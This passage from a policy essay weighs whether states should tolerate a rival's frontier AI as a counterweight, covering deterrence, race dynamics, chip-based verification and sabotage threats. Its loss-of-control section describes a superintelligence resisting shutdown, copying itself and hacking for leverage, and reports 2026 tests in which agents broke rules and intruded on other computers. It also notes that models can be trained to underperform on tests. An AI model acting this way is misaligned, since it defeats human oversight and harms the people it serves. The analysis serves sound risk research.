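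The gain in military capability must be sudden. If it came gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up, or see the danger early and interfere. Superintelligence must also break nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities does not have to obey it.

According to LawAI, Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable the systems an enemy uses to command its forces. Nobody has shown that either is possible, and LawAI thinks nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

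If both conditions held, the strengths of the victor and its rival would no longer combine against the third power. A third power that could disable each of them before either acted would not have to face their 90 and 50 units together. A rival that was clearly behind would then protect nobody, unlike China in the 1970s, whose few missiles and large army made it dangerous to attack. The counterweight would need to be almost level with the third power when the sudden gain came.

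### Who might attack an AI programme

A decisive advantage would be about the largest shift in power a state could expect, so it poses an extreme form of the commitment problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because it could provoke a preventive war. They point out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave China and Russia good reason to fear an American project when he expressed hope for an "eternal 1991", alluding to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

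In their account, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand what superintelligence means, if it can keep the project secret, or if the adversaries think they can win the race themselves. Secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. An adversary might choose a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to destroy the data centres and chip factories without provoking nuclear retaliation.

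A country close behind the leader may still hope to win, so it has less reason to bomb the leader than one that falls further behind each month. American export controls may therefore make a Chinese attack more likely if they work very well. This argument for tolerating a rival does not depend on there being a third power.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways such pressures could lead to war. It concludes that war is unlikely, but a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reports the same two findings.

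If the third power tried to preserve an AI monopoly by force, its target would be the next country about to get the same AI, which is the rival meant to restrain it. The third power may also find it easier to attack once it has a monopoly, because it could use its new AI to do so. A rival's AI programme could therefore be in most danger just before it became useful as a counterweight.

There are good reasons to think governments would hold back from attacking AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to strike them are hard to believe, because there would be hundreds of possible targets, intelligence about them would be unreliable, and there is no agreed point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they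 also cite a precedent for taking the risk, the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Beliefs about AI seem to matter as much as the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of human-level AI. Those who thought it would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI observes that this puts advisers in a difficult position, because convincing leaders that powerful AI is coming may also make an attack more likely.

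*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons. A state that expected to survive another country's lead in AI would have less reason to attack the leader and less need for a rival to protect it.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

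Fearon makes the strongest case against the idea that AI could give a state a decisive advantage in his chapter of the Perry World House collection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. The plan would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under realistic conditions, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

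The defender could also keep making the problem harder by building decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle bombs into enemy cities or send them by sea. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defences. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but says nuclear weapons might not then be among the five worst problems.

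North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country that small would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Even a country with a huge lead in AI would have to accept more risk than a nuclear-armed opponent that cared more about the outcome.

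If Fearon is right, nuclear states do not need a rival's AI to avoid conquest. Countries without nuclear weapons remain exposed, since AI could help an invader as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. They might still want a counterweight, but a rival's nuclear arsenal could limit the third power more reliably than the rival's AI, and a nuclear ally would be better than either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani likewise argue that how much is at stake in competition over AI depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives.

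Rendall and colleagues are less reassured than Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They also note that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

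Fearon argues persuasively that an attacker would struggle to be confident of success, since a leader would have to risk whole cities on an untested plan. His argument is weaker on timing. He accepts that states may need to rebuild their forces to keep them safe, which could be expensive and dangerous. But moving submarines or hiding more weapons takes years, and a sudden gain in AI might give states only months.

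### How much speed a balance can survive

Rivals have usually kept up with the best AI models. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates rely on imperfect benchmarks, and developers may tune their models to do well on them. Still, the estimates suggest that imitation, espionage or independent research has so far kept leads short.

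A short lead can matter a great deal if progress is fast enough. The table shows how many times stronger a leader would be than a follower at different rates of progress, assuming both improve along the same path.

| Follower's lag | Strength doubles every 2 years | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 128 times |
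| 12 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |

Two equally strong followers can match the leader together only if each has at least half its strength, which means being no more than one doubling behind. With a seven-month lag, they could match the leader if strength doubled every two years but would fall slightly short if it doubled every six months. If strength doubled every month, even a three-month lag would leave their combined strength at a quarter of the leader's.

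The relevant doubling time is that of military strength, which should grow more slowly than models improve. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained people and thousands of small decisions. Slow adoption limits how much the leader can gain during the follower's lag, though it does not shorten the lag. Brundage also expects slow procurement and a preference for human control to delay military AI, but he thinks competition will gradually make such delays intolerable. Cyberattacks are an exception because they need no new factories.

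Armed forces also differ in how well they adopt new technology. Fearon suspects that AI's main military benefit may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on the AI itself. So a rival with second-best models and excellent factories might be a better counterweight than other states would expect from its models' benchmark scores.

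Historical reasoning about counterweights is still useful if military strength takes years to double, rivals stay within one doubling of the leader, and nuclear forces survive. Governments would then have time to notice that a balance was failing and respond, as Castlereagh did when Prussia sided with Russia. But they would still be less certain about the rival's strength and intentions than if the counterweight were an army.

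The reasoning fails if strength doubles within weeks and the leader can disarm nuclear powers. No government could then correct a wrong estimate in time. A state that wanted a counterweight would have to help its rival catch up before progress accelerated, when most of its own officials might still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

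## Loss of control as a danger that a balance does not offset

The dangers of sparing a rival have so far come from what its leaders might decide to do. Iraqi tanks crossed into Kuwait because Saddam Hussein ordered them to. A frontier AI system might do as much harm or more without any order, and it could harm every state, including the one that tolerated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI comes to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

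Armies sometimes escape control too. Carthage's mercenaries turned on the city that had hired them, and in 1815 French regiments deserted Louis XVIII for Napoleon. But other soldiers could defeat these troops, who could not copy themselves. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving almost any goal it had. It could spread copies of itself online, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or talk people into leaving it running. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines such a system sending its own code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. A superintelligence built as a counterweight could change sides without its government's consent.

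In the three-state example, the rival's 50 units cancelled 50 of the third power's, but accident risks add up. If two countries each have a 3% chance of losing control of their AI, and the chances are independent, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of them will. The victor cannot easily avoid the added risk by limiting its rival to weaker AI, as the Allies limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, because a rival far behind the third power would be little use as a counterweight.

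### Why competition makes an accident more likely

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive in war has to take loss of control more seriously than others do, though they take no position on how likely it is. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its developer's army if it escaped. The sudden gain in capability that would make a lead decisive would also leave developers little time to learn how to control each new system, and methods that worked on one might fail on the next. Hiero's argument for a second holder of frontier AI is also strongest if superintelligence would be decisive, so a state would have the most reason to want a counterweight when an accident would do the most harm.

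Competition adds pressure to hurry. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. Even if most developers were careful, the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everyone. Two of the same writers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), add in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn when a system is dangerous, and these help little if the developer is unable to stop.

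Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of hurrying from the effect of having more developers. The model follows competing AI companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company. In the main version, adding companies does not change the industry's total risk unless companies also change how much compute they use to improve capabilities. The increases in risk below therefore come entirely from companies racing harder.

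| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these percentages are not forecasts. The companies compete for profit, while countries also compete for security. The reason for the pattern is more useful than the numbers, because each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the risk. A spared rival would have a similar reason to take too little care, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other countries.

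If the rival uses its AI against the third power, as the victor hopes, it may take even more risks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that fighting could lead states to deploy AI they cannot reliably control, in conditions where people struggle to notice and correct failures. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this.

### When self-interest favours a pause

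States might have selfish reasons not to race if an accident would hurt everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. It is a May 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

Each state in the model either races or pauses. A pause slows a state down but does not rule out its getting to superintelligence first. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. If it has paused, there is none. The payoffs are as follows:

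- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- A state that loses to a rival whose system stays under control gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. The catastrophe can be worse than a safe win is good, so *C* can exceed 1.

The chance of winning depends on the gap in ability between the two states and on how uncertain the technology is. Suppose the states are equally able, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper illustrates. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so neither state would then gain by breaking a mutual pause.

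Pausing while the other state races is much harder to justify, because the same formulas require *C* to exceed about 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states racing and both states pausing are stable outcomes, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Below 1.6, both race.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a choice like the one in the middle range, which they call a trust dilemma because each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the shared risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that adding shared risks to a game between rivals could create conditions for cooperation. But *Agreements Have a Clock*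 (2026) warns that a country that restrains only itself is exposed to foreign progress, and that domestic rules to slow AI can even raise global risk.

Fear of losing control may not stop a state from building superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But this comparison assumes that an American success ends the danger from China. If the United States succeeded and then tolerated a Chinese system with more than about an 11% chance of escaping control, not building would have been safer.

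Roussel and colleagues' model is less encouraging when one state is well behind, as a spared rival often is. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, while the follower races because racing improves its chance of overtaking the leader. A rival spared as a counterweight might therefore be the state most willing to gamble.

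On the other hand, a balance might reduce the pressure to race by making winning less valuable. If the loser keeps 30% of what a safe winner gets, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equal states falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. A counterweight that stopped any winner from dominating everyone could have this effect. But it would also add a competitor, and Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more competitors. Their model includes only two competitors, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

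The model also ends when the first state builds superintelligence, so it leaves out the risk of later failures. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecasts for human extinction are often nearer 5%.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6. In September 2026 six leading American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

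### Weighing domination against an accident

Accident risk can reverse the case for tolerating a rival. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state faces a 10% chance that the third power will dominate it, and the rival's AI would cut this to 4%. If domination is a loss of 100, tolerance reduces the expected loss by 6. The rival might also misuse its AI against the state. A 2% chance of this, again with a loss of 100, adds 2 to the expected loss, so tolerance still has a net benefit of 4 before accounting for accidents.

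Now suppose that tolerating the rival adds three percentage points to the chance that somebody loses control of an AI system, and that this would be a loss of 150. The added risk is an expected loss of 4.5, and tolerance leaves the state 0.5 worse off. If tolerance adds only one point, the expected loss is 1.5 and the state is 2.5 better off. The two policies are equally good when tolerance adds about 2.7 points.

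Setting the loss at 150 makes an accident only 1.5 times as bad as domination. Someone who expects an accident to cause human extinction would probably choose a much larger number. The table shows the net value of tolerance for different assumptions.

| Added chance of an accident | Loss of 150 | Loss of 400 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +2.5 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 points | +1 | −4 | −16 |
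| 3 points | −0.5 | −8 | −26 |

Some of the added risk may come from the third power's own laboratories. Suppose the third power has a 4% chance of losing control of its AI if it has no competitor, but a 5.5% chance if a rival makes it hurry. If the rival has a 1.6% chance of losing control of its own AI, the chance that at least one of them does is about 7%. Tolerating the rival has then added about three percentage points of risk, and about half of that increase would remain even if the rival never made a mistake.

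Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to tell one point from three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government could reach either answer in the example by choosing figures that many experts would accept.

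### How far the objection reaches

People who think loss of control is very unlikely can accept this arithmetic and still favour tolerance. Some writers suggest that a superintelligence would adopt the values humans would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on such values, and that a system might recognise these values without acting on them.

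In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents had acted outside their authority during tests, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that current systems can knowingly break rules to get a reward, and that developers do not always prevent it. But people could still stop the agents, so the incidents fall well short of the loss of control described above. They do not show how likely a more capable system would be to escape permanently, or how much a second country's AI programme would add to that chance.

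Removing the rival would not make the third power's AI safe. A sole developer could still lose control of its AI, as in the 4% figure above, or keep control and abuse it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a decisive system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Other states therefore have another reason to want a counterweight, even to a friendly third power. A rival's AI would probably do little for the third power's own citizens, but it might limit what a new dictator could do abroad.

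A second country's AI might also help to contain a system that had escaped. This is plausible if the escaped system is only moderately capable, but much less plausible if it is decisive, which Katzke and Futerman define as stronger than any likely coalition of armies and other AI systems.

Finally, rivals can share safety methods, since no state gains when another loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could also exchange emergency plans, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues think could reduce the harm (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). In the invented example, cutting the added risk from three points to one would be worth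 3 to the tolerating state, enough to turn its small loss into a gain.

Competitors might use some of this extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies keep to their original speed. But they respond by putting more compute into capability research, and the chance ends up at 66%.

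## Terms on which a rival's AI could be accepted

The companies in Gan's model slow down once a common rule binds them all, but no higher authority can impose such a rule on countries. The Western powers relied on inspection, NATO command and a limit on the size of West Germany's army. Researchers have proposed rough equivalents for AI. Caps on compute would replace the troop limit, sealed devices containing the AI chips would carry out much of the inspection, and states could switch off one another's chips. Other proposals depend on promises from the leading state or on threats of sabotage.

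### Controls built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the case would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about what the AI chip had done. Many devices could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or any details of the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing keys and could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

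The devices could only report what the chips do, but then a state could stop cooperating at any time and the others would have to retaliate. Or the devices could enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. They would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them, and might stop working without an approved update about every three months. A state that could make its own chips could still leave by producing ordinary ones, but this would take time and the others could respond. Enforcement through the devices comes closer to solving the commitment problem than a written promise does.

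The states would also have to trust the devices. Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for each device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 5,000 the chance would be over 99%, but with a single device only 0.1%. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a secret training cluster than at preventing the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised device.

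States could also train models on chips that have no such device. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how to track specialised AI chips and enforce a limit on them, but leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics chips to break an agreement. It assesses only technical feasibility, not whether governments would tolerate the intrusion.

### Limits meant to preserve a balance

Aarne and Petrie use the term "balance of power guarantees" for measures that stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others in AI. The table covers most of their options.

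| What states would agree to | Who would check | Response to a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the compute used to train a model | Sealed devices | The chips refuse, or other states retaliate | Better algorithms do more with the same compute |
| Cap each state's total data-centre compute | Officials who track chip supplies | Other states retaliate | Hidden chips, and better algorithms again |
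| Cap models' measured abilities | Sealed devices that run tests | The chips refuse, or other states retaliate | Developers can train models to underperform on tests |
| Share the leading models | The states that receive them | Other states retaliate | The leader has to give up its advantage |
| Let each bloc disable the others' chips | Each bloc | The other blocs withhold operating licences | A bloc could use this power for other purposes |
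| Build frontier AI only in a shared project | Members, using sealed devices elsewhere | Other states retaliate | Rivals have to run the project together |

Aarne and Petrie point out that algorithmic progress would continue under a cap on training compute. Suppose two states may use equal amounts, but one doubles the efficiency of its algorithms every year while the other improves its own by 50%. After three years, the first gets about 2.4 times as much from the same compute, and neither has broken the agreement. A state with more chips could also use the spare ones to run AI systems that search for better algorithms, which could in turn improve those systems. A cap on total compute would slow this feedback but not stop it.

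*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how to check limits on the research itself, which could close part of this gap. It warns that work on verifying these limits could also help people evade them. Algorithmic ideas are much harder to count than chips, and a researcher can carry them across a border in their head.

States would also have to agree on how much compute each may have. A freeze at May 2025 levels would have left the United States with five times as much as China, by Segal's figures. Equality would have required the United States to give up four-fifths of its compute, or to stop building until China caught up. Britain and Germany agreed on a ratio for their fleets in 1935 partly because Germany was still far below its share, so neither side had to scrap any ships.

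The power to disable chips looks most like NATO's control of West German forces. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it often, but they think it would give lagging countries some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The Soviet Union, however, had no control over West Germany's army. If the United States and China could each disable the other's chips, a middle power that wanted Chinese AI to hold back the United States would be relying on a counterweight that Washington could disable. Since China could also disable American chips, the arrangement might still prevent either country from dominating, though this would depend much more on the mutual veto than on the strength of China's AI.

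Sharing models would leave the counterweight in place. A leader could put a copy of its best model on sealed chips in another country. The recipient could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Even if the terms barred the leader from taking the model back, the recipient would still depend on the leader for the next one.

A shared project would most reduce the added risk of an accident, because it would leave one frontier developer instead of two. Its closest precedent in the German case is the European Defence Community, which failed largely because France would have had to merge its own army into it. Washington and Beijing would have to give up more than France and West Germany, and they trust each other much less.

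None of these measures directs a rival's AI against a particular state, as NATO's deployment of West German divisions directed them against the Soviet bloc. Aarne and Petrie consider using sealed devices to restrict military AI to defence, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. A chip cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

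### Promises from the leading state

A state would have less need for a counterweight if it believed the leading AI power would never use its AI to destroy other countries' independence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise this. They worry that another country might otherwise start a preventive war, even if the decisive advantage it feared was impossible.

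They give two reasons to doubt the promise. A state with overwhelming power would gain far more by breaking its word than it would today, and it might care less about punishment. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders might take over or the existing ones might want more once they could have it.

Patell and Guest adapt a model from Fearon to compare ways of making the promise costly. In the invented example below, domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and holding back is worth zero before any costs.

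| Signal | Payoff from dominating | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise that costs 30 in reputation to break | 70 | 0 |
| Spending 30 in advance, whatever happens later | 70 | −30 |
| A deposit of 120, returned only if the leader holds back | −20 | 0 |

The public promise fails because the penalty for breaking it is smaller than the gain. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' goodwill. Spending money in advance is no better, because the leading state loses the money whether or not it dominates, and still gains 100 by dominating. An aggressive leading state would gladly pay to avoid a preventive war while it built its AI. Later costs have the same defect if they are equally unavoidable.

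The deposit is the most promising of the three because it can make aggression unprofitable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. But a deposit that looks huge now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. An aggressive leading state might also recapture the chips, but it would have to act before the host could destroy them.

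Patell and Guest also consider an automatic penalty, under which American military data centres would lose power if the United States struck first. Other measures would make domination impossible instead of punishing it. A weapon could be designed to work only after an enemy had attacked, but adversaries would have to believe that there were no other weapons and that nobody could fool the sensors. AI models could refuse to help dominate other countries, but developers cannot yet make them do so reliably. A model that did refuse might still help to invent a dual-use technology, or build a successor without the restriction.

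The United States could take more modest steps now. It could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons and of decisions to go to war. Even these steps need careful drafting. A war-powers law proposed in 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

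These weaker signals could still be enough if the adversary is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it for conquest. The overall danger is 10%. If the adversary would start a war only above 8%, measures that cut the 40% to 20% would lower the overall danger to 5% and prevent the war. They would not help much against an adversary that was already certain of all three.

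### Threats of sabotage

In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's Multipolar Strategy, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Tolerance under MAIM is conditional, because a state would leave its rival's ordinary AI services alone but attack a project that could let the rival dominate or that might escape the rival's control. Hendrycks now gives fully automated AI research as the main example of what would justify an attack.

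Under the proposal, a state that saw such a project would begin with espionage and covert interference, such as corrupting training data. If those failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and not fortifying them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, would help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Joint off-switches could eventually replace some of the sabotage.

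Critics have concentrated on the red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with the clear red line of a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that favours halting superintelligence development, adds that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. By the time a state has fully automated its research, the others may have very little time left.

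Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without specifying exactly what would trigger retaliation. The United States has never said which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also say that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a foreign government may not know how much of a company's research is done by AI. The reply about timing is stronger, but it depends on a forecast.

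Hidden projects are a related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state must know about a project before it can threaten to sabotage it. Espionage could provide the first evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues say a previously unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But they also recommend that those companies protect their models from terrorists, and better security would keep out many foreign spies too.

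MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful, and that defending against attack would use money a state could otherwise spend on research. For a state that only wants a balance, sabotage might be enough if it slowed both sides equally, but not if one side were better at it.

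The most serious objection is that the threat could itself cause a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost obsessively and may attack by mistake. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps would make it more manageable. The temptation to attack would probably exist without MAIM, but a government that had publicly promised to attack would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

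Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and protecting their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want those data centres to stay vulnerable. The disagreement is largely about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so no state would face a single last chance to prevent a rival's dominance. If he is wrong, a well-protected project could be impossible to stop.

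MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. That would make the threat clearer, but states would no longer be tolerating a rival's frontier AI, because the rival could not build it at all.

### What exists in late 2026

The existing measures are mostly American controls on chips. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology to track advanced chips' locations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and tell the American government if they suspected that any had reached a prohibited user (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor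 smuggling*). A House committee approved the bill in March, but it was not yet law in November, when some members of Congress hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

This kind of tracking could later help verify a cap on compute. For now, it helps one side keep chips from the other, and it cannot show what anyone is using a chip for.

The sealed devices are still at the research stage. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 reports on them. Some commercial chips already encrypt the data they process, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full technology could take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found many mechanisms that were still concepts or early designs and far fewer that were ready to use.

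The US and China could discuss limits in their dialogue, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect it to extend from incident warnings to comprehensive AI rules. Even for the warnings, each government would have to make its own companies report incidents and agree with the other on which incidents to share.

The two countries have also made narrow promises about military AI. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions is less formal, since no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither promise came with inspections or a penalty.

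Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a mutual power to disable chips, a shared frontier project, a deposit of chips abroad or MAIM. Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. West Germany accepted limits in return for an army, a place in NATO and American protection, but the American chip controls offer China nothing comparable.
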